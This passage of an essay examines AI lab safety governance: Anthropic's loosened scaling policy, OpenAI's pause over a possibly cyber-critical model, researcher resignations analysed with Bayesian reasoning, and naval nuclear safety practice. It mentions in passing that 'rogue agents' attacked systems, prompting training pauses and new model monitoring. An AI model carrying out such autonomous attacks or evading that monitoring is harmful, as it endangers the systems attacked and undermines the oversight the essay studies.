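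Anthropic also changed some of its standards after missing them. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days late, then doubled the permitted interval between rounds. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic's argument that rushing makes tests worse is plausible. But NASA's engineers also had a plausible reason each time they relaxed a limit that the shuttle had exceeded.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

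Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that he wanted such policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says he never meant them to bring about a substantial voluntary pause.

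He thinks the old policy did the first of these well in one case. Making a model resist jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around its safeguards, requires work from many teams with other priorities and different ideas of what is dangerous. He expects that without a written goal, some people would have worked on it, others wouldn't have, and the protection would have been weak. This is good evidence against the claim that staff belief can substitute for formal controls, because many of Anthropic's staff already feared AI but, by his account, still needed a formal policy to coordinate them.

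Karnofsky's criticism concerns the higher levels. Readers generally took the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the company down almost as much. Declaring that a model had become that capable could therefore do Anthropic enormous damage, and he saw little benefit to the public.

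He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

A simple calculation shows why honest people would feel it. Let *p* be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, declaring this prevents harm worth *B*. If it hasn't, the declaration wastes *C*. The declaration is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

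*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose that *B* is 9. If the required response has a downside of 1, staff should declare the threshold crossed once they think this is more than 10% likely. If the response is a long pause with a downside of 9, they should wait until they think it is more than 50% likely. Staff can therefore be honest and still let the model look much more dangerous before they declare the threshold crossed.

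A lighter response would not necessarily help. If a declaration led only to a published report, the company might lose 0.1 but prevent only a tenth of the harm, or 0.9. The threshold for a declaration would return to 10%, but each declaration would prevent far less harm. Alternatively, someone outside the company who would not bear the losses from a pause could estimate *p*. Karnofsky supports outside review but considers it too experimental for Anthropic to require yet at lower capability levels.

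Rigid rules can also commit a company to the wrong work. The old security standard led Anthropic to work hard on limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff who find a measure unreasonable may also follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

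Karnofsky is equally doubtful that a pause would persuade anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't show that its models' weapons risk was low enough to do without ASL-3. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could spend years in this "grey zone", unable to prove either safety or danger. He thinks that pausing during that time would look like crying wolf, and that competitors would see an opportunity.

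These arguments are strong against promising something unachievable but weaker for removing the promise to pause, since Anthropic could have kept that promise for a few thresholds whose safeguards it knew how to build. Karnofsky replies that he can't define in advance when a pause would be right. He relies instead on public goals, embarrassment and poor performance reviews to make staff do the work.

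Karnofsky also concedes that the text of the new policy doesn't ensure good Risk Reports. He expects most of the benefit to come from employees who take the policy seriously and from other companies copying the visible results. Version 3.0 depends more on shared belief than the old policy did, and in this respect it moves towards mission-driven self-governance. Even so, Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

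### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Critics object more to what Anthropic's staff had said about the old policy than to the contents of the new one. A commenter on Karnofsky's post reports that employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast, and that they told the commenter to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

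Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding commitment, but stresses that it had always kept the right to revise the policy. He seems to be correct about both the law and the policy's wording. A policy can state clearly when a company will pause and still allow the company to change those terms. But someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment needed to know how easily the company could withdraw it, and the staff's assurances made that seem harder than it was.

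The same commenter had long argued that Anthropic could not secure itself against state-backed hackers and would change the requirement before having to meet it. The commenter was right, but recalls that almost every employee who heard the prediction dismissed it. If this one critic's recollection is accurate, the employees' shared belief in AI risk did not help them judge whether their company would keep its commitment.

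Williams and Freund were somewhat negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas Anthropic would attract less attention by saying in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and defending the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the new reports. Anthropic also still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

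They changed their minds mostly because of the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to play down the extra risk from its models. They prefer that it drop the promise and explain why, partly because they already doubted that it would pause. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company produces in such a structured way, and they point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

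This verdict seems fair, although Anthropic had more than those three options. It could have made commitments that don't depend on what rivals do. Williams and Freund themselves suggest guaranteeing minimum staffing for its safety goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

They also thought that the policy's value would depend on how Anthropic carried it out. The evidence from the August 2026 Risk Report is mixed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had disclosed an 11-month gap in the filters on exchanges with its contractors. The filters are part of ASL-3, which Anthropic had promised to maintain. The Risk Report made the failure public, as its designers had hoped, but for 11 months neither the written rule nor the staff's concern about bioweapons had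 led Anthropic to restore the filters.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In August 2026 OpenAI applied a written threshold that called for a halt. The threshold is part of its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains the framework's highest level for hacking, called Critical. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

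Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the framework as committing OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

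OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions) on its latest models intended for release. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone required roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

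Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause is some evidence against him, though he could reasonably answer that two weeks is not significant. The pause also shows that a company will sometimes declare a threshold crossed, or possibly crossed, even when doing so is expensive.

It is unclear how much the framework contributed, because the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI's own account lists the break-in as one of two reasons for urgency and says the company paused some work immediately afterward. Outside experts had suggested in July that the models involved might already have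 crossed OpenAI's limits. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level below Critical.

OpenAI also decided what counted as a halt. Some training and testing of Astra continued because the company judged that this work met the new security requirements. Continuing may have been sensible, since a model in a secure environment can help researchers test safeguards. But OpenAI interpreted its promise to halt further development loosely, and nobody outside the company had to approve that interpretation.

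OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it announced the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company wants the new version to cover dangers during training as well as after release, which would fix a weakness. The revision will be an improvement only if it keeps a clear requirement to stop.

Anthropic said that month that its own findings did not require a pause, but by early September it had revealed that it too had temporarily stopped some advanced training because of concern about attacks by rogue agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies paused, although only OpenAI still had a written commitment to do so; Anthropic had dropped its own. Two cases can't show that the commitment made the difference, but OpenAI's framework clearly gave critics a specific sentence to hold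 the company to before it acted.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Events at Anthropic in November tested Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI research, which the company meets if it observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress.

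Anthropic had made this threshold harder to meet in July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, required progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Version 3.4 adds that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If progress would have slowed to half that earlier pace without AI, and AI's help brought it back up, it would have met the April test but not the July one. Anthropic argued that a merely steady pace gives no strong reason to expect runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect.

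Anthropic then declared that it had met even the stricter test. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when candour doesn't oblige it to do the impossible. However, the declaration appeared in a prospectus about a week before Anthropic priced its shares. Misleading investors can be very expensive, so securities law may explain the candour as much as the new policy does.

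Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to research stronger security, keep detailed logs of its AI development, run alignment tests and produce a Risk Report with outside review. Only the promises that depend on its competitors would require it to delay development, for instance if it had clear evidence that no rival would soon build a similar model. That condition is unlikely to apply because other companies are so close behind.

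Less than three weeks later, Amodei nonetheless announced the delay in pretraining. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that he also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Those who think staff belief can substitute for formal controls can fairly cite this as restraint that no rule required. But the same leaders can decide when to end the delay and the pause, and Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

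### Who can change the rules

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people also decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead with a model. This arrangement is better than Mulloy's because they can't amend the policy without the board, and the trust can elect most of the board. But the two people who draft changes to the rules are also the ones most likely to find those rules inconvenient.

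If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. But the board can change that requirement without the trust's approval. Anthropic could close this gap by giving the trust a veto over any amendment that loosens the policy.

Anthropic can amend its policy without notice, because it only has to publish an amendment by the day it takes effect. A company could instead make stricter rules effective immediately and looser ones effective after 90 days. With that delay, version 3.0 would have taken effect on 25 May 2026. Anthropic would have had to judge Mythos Preview, which it assessed in April, by the old threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, and either show that the model fell short or write the required case about harmful goals. Critics would have had time to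 object, and staff would have known that nobody could loosen the threshold for a model already being tested.

A waiting period would sometimes prolong a useless measure, which is Karnofsky's main worry. Three months of wasted effort is usually tolerable, and the trust could approve exceptions when the old rule was itself dangerous.

Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, saying that version 3.0 took about a year of hard work. The four later revisions took less than five months in total, although they were much smaller. The effort a revision takes is also an unreliable barrier, because it depends on how many colleagues object. A company whose staff all accepted a looser rule could adopt it quickly.

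Law can impose penalties that the company doesn't control. The EU's AI Act already requires frontier developers to have a safety framework, and Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations, so amending the Responsible Scaling Policy does not release it from those obligations. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would also require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. He described Anthropic's recent voluntary steps as a start on following these principles, which he hopes to formalize over time. Until then, Anthropic can reverse those steps without breaking a law or amending its policy.

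## What departures from AI companies show

An employee who thinks a company has loosened its safety rules too far can resign and say so in public, as several people have done since 2020. Critics see these resignations as evidence that safety cultures at AI companies are failing. People who think staff belief can substitute for formal controls can answer that employees who give up such good jobs over safety must take the danger seriously. Which interpretation is right depends on why they left, and on how many others left quietly or stayed.

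### People who left OpenAI

In the first major departure, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 and founded Anthropic. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), they were concerned about OpenAI's safety protocols and argued that their own approach was more responsible. Leaving let them continue their research on their own terms, but it also added another company to the race they feared.

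In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, according to Fortune (2024). The other, Jan Leike, had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, The American Bazaar reported, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

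Later reporting gave some support to Leike's complaint. In 2023, OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but the New Yorker found that the team received only about 1–2%, according to Tech Brew.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He thought the company was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. In August he told Fortune (2024) that staff who wanted to publish research on AGI risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He suspected that other safety researchers had left for similar reasons but could not speak for all of them. OpenAI did not comment.

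Others left for milder or more mixed reasons. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 because he expected to have more impact, and more freedom to publish, at a nonprofit. OpenAI offered to support his work. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, thought she too could do more from outside, but she also cited a change in workplace culture after other important staff left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

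### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose his. After journalists reported the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the requirement and released most former employees from the agreement.

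Unlike a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement agreement can stop someone from criticizing a company even on the basis of public facts. AI companies have good reasons to use confidentiality agreements to protect secrets.

In June 2024, 13 people, six of them anonymous, signed the "Right to Warn" letter. They argued that AI companies had little obligation to share the important information they held about risks, and that contracts silenced the few people who could hold the companies to account. Burga (2024) covered the letter for Time in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*.

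The signers asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and protection for people who go public when other channels fail. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and pointed to its hotline. Like the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later, these worried insiders asked for more restraint.

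The issue came up again in October 2026, when New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese digest of the interviews, mentions that companies may make departing staff sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity. The eight left in different years, so this could refer to OpenAI's old terms.

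### Sharma and Coxon at Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left in February 2026. His resignation letter, posted online in *Why I Left Anthropic*, became famous for warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma meant a series of connected crises, not only AI. He praised his colleagues' kindness and integrity, said he had achieved what he wanted to at the company, and hoped to study poetry.

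His criticism of Anthropic was brief. He had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the company, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had written about this in more detail in two internal documents, one about internal transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. An outsider can't tell from the letter whether Anthropic had given in to these pressures or was handling them well.

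At least four prominent people publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI that week, according to Tech Brew (2026). It would be a mistake to count all four departures as protests about extinction. Zoë Hitzig, one of the four, left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, not over catastrophic risk. CNN (2026) also noted that Silicon Valley is known for high turnover.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September was a more direct protest. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI from 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, looking for a more cautious approach. Four months later he left the industry, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better than OpenAI's but were still racing.

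Coxon considered both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, and thought private companies should not be making this decision alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He did not accuse either company of faking that work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it might, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight.

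Anthropic responded that it had always been open about AI's benefits and risks, and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. This doesn't really answer Coxon, whose main complaint was about where the race was leading. But given his statement, critics can't fairly cite his departure as evidence that Anthropic had already broken its safety rules.

### How much one resignation proves

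Suppose that protest exits, meaning public resignations over safety, are twice as likely at a company whose safety culture is eroding as at one whose culture is healthy. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, one exit doubles the odds of erosion:

odds after the exit = 2 × odds before the exit.

Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the company's culture was eroding had odds of 1 to 4. After the resignation, the odds are 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. The resignation is a good reason to look more closely at the company, but a healthy culture is still twice as likely as an eroding one.

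Three departures would multiply the odds by eight and raise the chance to 67%, but only if the three people decided independently. Campbell left partly because others had left before her. Leike and Sutskever worked on the same team and had both been through the board crisis six months earlier. Later departures add less evidence when they share a cause with earlier ones.

Coxon's report that he saw no compromise on safety should count as well as his decision to quit. Suppose someone in his position had a 50% chance of noticing a compromise if the culture was eroding, and no chance if it was healthy. His report would then halve the odds of erosion, bringing the chance back to 20%. The 50% may be too high for a pretraining researcher who stayed four months. For example, he may have had no reason to notice the 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filters for contractors. If his chance of noticing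 was lower, his report is weaker evidence of a healthy culture.

The size of the company also matters, because a large company will have some protest exits even if its culture is healthy. Suppose that each employee has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a protest exit in a year at a healthy company and a two-in-1,000 chance at an eroding one. A company with 5,000 staff should then expect five such exits a year if it is healthy and ten if it is not. If people decide independently, seeing exactly *n* exits multiplies the odds of erosion by about

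2ⁿ × e⁻⁵.

Each exit still doubles the odds, but the factor e⁻⁵ (about 0.007) accounts for everyone who could have left in protest that year and didn't.

| Protest exits in the year | Odds of erosion multiplied by | Chance of erosion, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 8 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 63% |

On these invented rates, three people leaving in protest in a year would be strong evidence that the company was healthy. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and Nolan observed in September that most such public criticism was aimed at OpenAI. That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic, but outsiders don't know the real rates and hear only from people who choose to explain why they left.

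### Why public departures are a poor sample

People who resign in protest are an unrepresentative sample of staff. They are probably more worried than average, more disillusioned with their managers, or better able to afford to leave. Colleagues who stayed may have seen the same events and judged them acceptable, so a reporter who interviews only former employees will tend to hear a bleak account.

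The people who stay are not a random sample either. Some have unvested equity, and some may have become used to things that would alarm a newcomer. Zarkesh recognized the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he had left. Simply trusting the people who stay would therefore be the wrong way to correct for the bias of those who leave.

Contracts that stop former staff from criticizing a company make it hard to compare companies by their departures. If one company loses 12 people over safety and its contracts keep nine of them quiet, while another loses five who can all speak freely, the public sees three protests at the first and five at the second. The company with the worse problem looks better. A warm farewell is also hard to interpret if the person could have lost money by writing a critical one. There is no evidence that this influenced what Sutskever wrote, but because of OpenAI's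 terms at the time, outsiders had a reason to discount praise from anyone who left.

Even sincere and outspoken people who leave AI companies may disagree about what went wrong. The eight people New York Magazine interviewed gave reasons that included loss of control over AI, work with the military, and a belief that they could study unemployment better elsewhere. According to 不懂经, they had known about the risks from the beginning, and some had joined because of them, but they lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Staff described leaders who listened carefully and promised changes but did not make them.

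If that account is right, the departures are better evidence about whether belief in AI risk influenced decisions than about whether that belief had faded. Employees could be as frightened as ever and still leave because their fear did not change the company's decisions.

### How departures change who remains

Departures can also weaken a healthy safety culture. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 staff are deeply concerned about catastrophe. Ten of the 40 resign, and the company replaces them with ten people, two of whom are deeply concerned. The share of deeply concerned staff falls from 40% to 32%, although nobody has changed their mind.

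If the company assigned people at random to teams of five, the chance that a given team had no deeply concerned member would rise from about 8% to 15%. The actual loss could be worse, because people who resign over safety often knew where the problems were. After Sutskever and Leike left, Fortune (2024) reported that the departures had raised questions about whether OpenAI's safety team was gradually being hollowed out.

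The same process can make a company look healthier as its culture gets weaker. If a company starts with 40 deeply concerned staff and a quarter of those remaining resign each year, ten leave in the first year, about eight in the second and about six in the third. Resignations fall because fewer concerned staff remain, but someone counting only resignations would see steady improvement.

Some concerned staff take their beliefs to a competitor. Leike now leads safety research at Anthropic, and Coxon first made the same move. The industry then keeps its worried researchers, who may do better work together than they did apart. Publishing that work could benefit everyone. But the company they left becomes less cautious. If the greatest danger comes from the least careful developer, the move could increase total risk even though it improves the safety culture at the company they join.

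When employees resign to enforce safety, the company loses people who might have objected to its next decision, though this doesn't mean that worried employees have a duty to stay. A rule requiring an outside test would still apply after the ten people had left, but the company would need competent staff to carry it out.

### What leaving at personal cost can show

On the opposite reading, a resignation is a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not gain from it. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, which makes it very hard to argue that he was exaggerating the danger to raise the company's value. He still holds OpenAI equity, but he attacked both companies, so it seems far-fetched that he planned to profit by helping OpenAI. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was also a costly signal, because he expected to lose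 equity he had already earned.

Not everyone who resigns in protest gives up as much money. Axios noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Someone who leaves a famous company may also gain an audience or a new career. Even giving up a lot of money shows only that the person believes what they say, not that they have estimated the danger correctly.

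Others at Anthropic have supported Coxon's claim about what insiders believe. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with him, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called the account "broadly accurate". In an internal chat seen by the New York Times, one employee wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Messages written for colleagues are less likely to be marketing than a company's public statements. A few messages can't establish what everyone thinks, but together with the public replies they are good evidence that the fear is real and fairly common at Anthropic.

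He also claimed that some senior people express much greater fear in private than in public. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that nobody can independently verify this.

Resignations can inform the public even when they reveal little that is new. Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets, according to Gizmodo, yet his post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Leike's post had 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million in its first two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Such pressure might eventually lead to laws, which would restrain a company more reliably than a resignation.

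But a large audience is not evidence that a warning is true. Lichtenberg attributes much of the reaction to timing, because Americans were already turning against data centres. He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread true or false warnings. Leike's post had a small fraction of Coxon's audience but was probably better evidence about a company's safety culture, because he had led one of its main safety teams and complained about how the company treated safety work.

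Departing employees are most useful when they can describe specific failures, but confidentiality agreements restrict that kind of detail. Sharma warned publicly that the world was in peril but couldn't publish his analysis of Anthropic's accountability. Companies could let departing staff give such material to an outside assessor who is bound to protect trade secrets. Outsiders would then learn whether someone who left with a vague statement knew of a serious problem.

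David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned at the start of October 2026, around the time of the three dismissals there. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, which made him one of its longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error, improving its safeguards after it found problems, and that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which become larger as models become more capable.

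Robinson called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but wrote that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

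## Naval Reactors and other organizations that pair strong culture with strict rules

The US Navy has long run its nuclear reactors with the kind of layered backup and careful planning that Robinson wanted AI companies to copy. Naval Reactors, the organization in charge of them, picks its staff very carefully and spends years teaching them to respect the danger. Its engineers still put almost every technical decision in writing, and other engineers check it, which suggests that a strong safety culture doesn't make formal controls less necessary.

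### How Naval Reactors works

Naval Reactors is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and is responsible for the reactors on the Navy's nuclear-powered ships from design to disposal. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, founded it in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) counts 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and three moored training ships in operation at the end of 2025.

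NASA (2003) studied Naval Reactors in detail to find practices worth copying. At least two senior engineers interviewed each officer who applied to run a reactor at sea, and then the director interviewed the officer and made the final decision. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) says that as director he still interviews hundreds of candidates himself. He also says it is getting harder to attract and keep qualified staff because other employers want them too.

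New officers spend 24 weeks studying theory and another 24 learning to run a working reactor, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). They must qualify again when they join a ship. Rickover wanted operators to understand the reasons for a procedure as well as its steps.

This resembles the slow socialization that Ouchi thought a clan needed, but Naval Reactors does not rely on it to fill the gaps in its rules. Frank Bowman, the director when NASA visited, said workers must follow procedures strictly. If conditions don't match the procedure, they must stop until engineers have reworked it. Operators need good judgement to notice the mismatch, but they are not supposed to improvise around it.

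Naval Reactors also has a procedure for disagreement. When a laboratory recommends a technical change, the decision goes through four steps.

1. The laboratory's engineers write their recommendation without getting headquarters' agreement in advance. They must include any dissenting opinions and explain why they did not follow them.
2. An engineer at headquarters drafts a reply and sends it to the technical sections it affects. The director receives a copy on pink paper and can put the reply on hold.
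3. Each reviewer decides whether the reply is right in their own field and suitable overall.
4. If the reviewers and the engineer cannot agree, those who object write a dissent. The director then makes the decision or asks for more analysis.

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring had to persuade busy executives by email. A Naval Reactors reviewer with the same worry could hold up the decision until the director dealt with it. Managers there are also supposed to look for objections when nobody raises any.

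Headquarters keeps its own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards. In 2003 it had about 70 at each laboratory and six to 20 at each shipyard. The senior ones wrote to the director every two weeks and did not have to go through the managers whose work they monitored. Captains of nuclear ships wrote every three months, or monthly during maintenance.

These letters and reports cover very small problems. In 1991 congressional auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the programme's land-based reactors. Most concerned trivial events such as blown fuses and loose wires, but staff had reviewed them thoroughly. In one course for future captains, one instructor lectures on megacuries of radioactivity and a second then lectures on picocuries, a unit 10¹⁸ times smaller. The instructors want captains to deal with tiny leaks before they grow.

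### Who can overrule the director

The director has unusual protection from pressure. The executive order governing the programme, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, sets an eight-year term, which the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy can end early only if they both agree. Under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, the director reports to the Secretary of Energy through another official but also has direct access to the Secretary. Bowman (2000) told senators in *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* that he also had direct access to the Secretary of the Navy. An official who wanted a ship finished sooner could not easily replace a director who insisted on another test.

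Naval Reactors has programme managers who manage cost and schedule, but they need the relevant technical managers to agree to any critical decision. Headquarters also approves every design detail and procedure, according to a Department of Energy summary of the programme's testimony. In 2003 the programme's main contractors received their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they earned nothing extra by finishing early. An AI company employee who holds shares, by contrast, may lose a lot of money from a delay.

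One feature of the programme does support the substitution claim. Its reactor safety section is small and has no special veto. NASA concluded that Naval Reactors had built safety so deeply into everyone's job that it didn't need a separate safety office. A strong culture seems to have replaced a common formal control, but this was possible because every affected section had to review each decision and put any unresolved objection in writing. A company that abolished its safety department without requiring such reviews and written objections would be copying only part of the arrangement.

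The arrangement also depends heavily on the director, who settles disputes that nobody else can. A careless director with an eight-year term could do a lot of harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, provides some outside scrutiny by reviewing the safety analyses for new naval designs.

### The reactor record

Naval Reactors had never had a reactor accident when NASA studied it, and its later official reports mention none. By the end of 2024 it had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation. Its ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

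This record is strong, but it doesn't prove that an accident is nearly impossible. If no accident happens in 7,600 reactor-years, the true rate could still be as high as

3/7,600, or about 1 in 2,500 per reactor-year,

at 95% confidence. Naval Reactors was operating 97 reactors at the end of 2024, so at that rate it would have an accident about every 26 years. The evidence is still far better than the shuttle's 24 safe flights, and better than any AI company could obtain from a few model releases.

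Mueller and colleagues also report that the ships and their bases have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity near the shore in each of the last 55 years. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the seawater one submarine displaces. Naval Reactors produced these figures itself, but earlier surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency were consistent with them.

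The Soviet navy had several serious reactor accidents, including an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people, so reactor technology alone does not explain the American navy's safety record. However, the two navies differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which American practice mattered most.

The official record also covers only the reactors, so it leaves out the loss of two US Navy nuclear submarines, USS Thresher in 1963 and USS Scorpion in 1968, with a total of 228 people aboard.

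### What the Navy changed after the loss of Thresher

The submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best explanation. A pipe joint probably failed and let water into the engine room, where spray short-circuited electrical equipment. The reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

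Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this kind. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors examined 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique and found that 14% were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. But the inspection was not a hold point, because it was done on the understanding that it would not delay the ship.

Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to make sure that a submarine keeps water out and can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy must certify the design, materials, construction and testing of every part critical to this purpose, both when the submarine is new and throughout its life.

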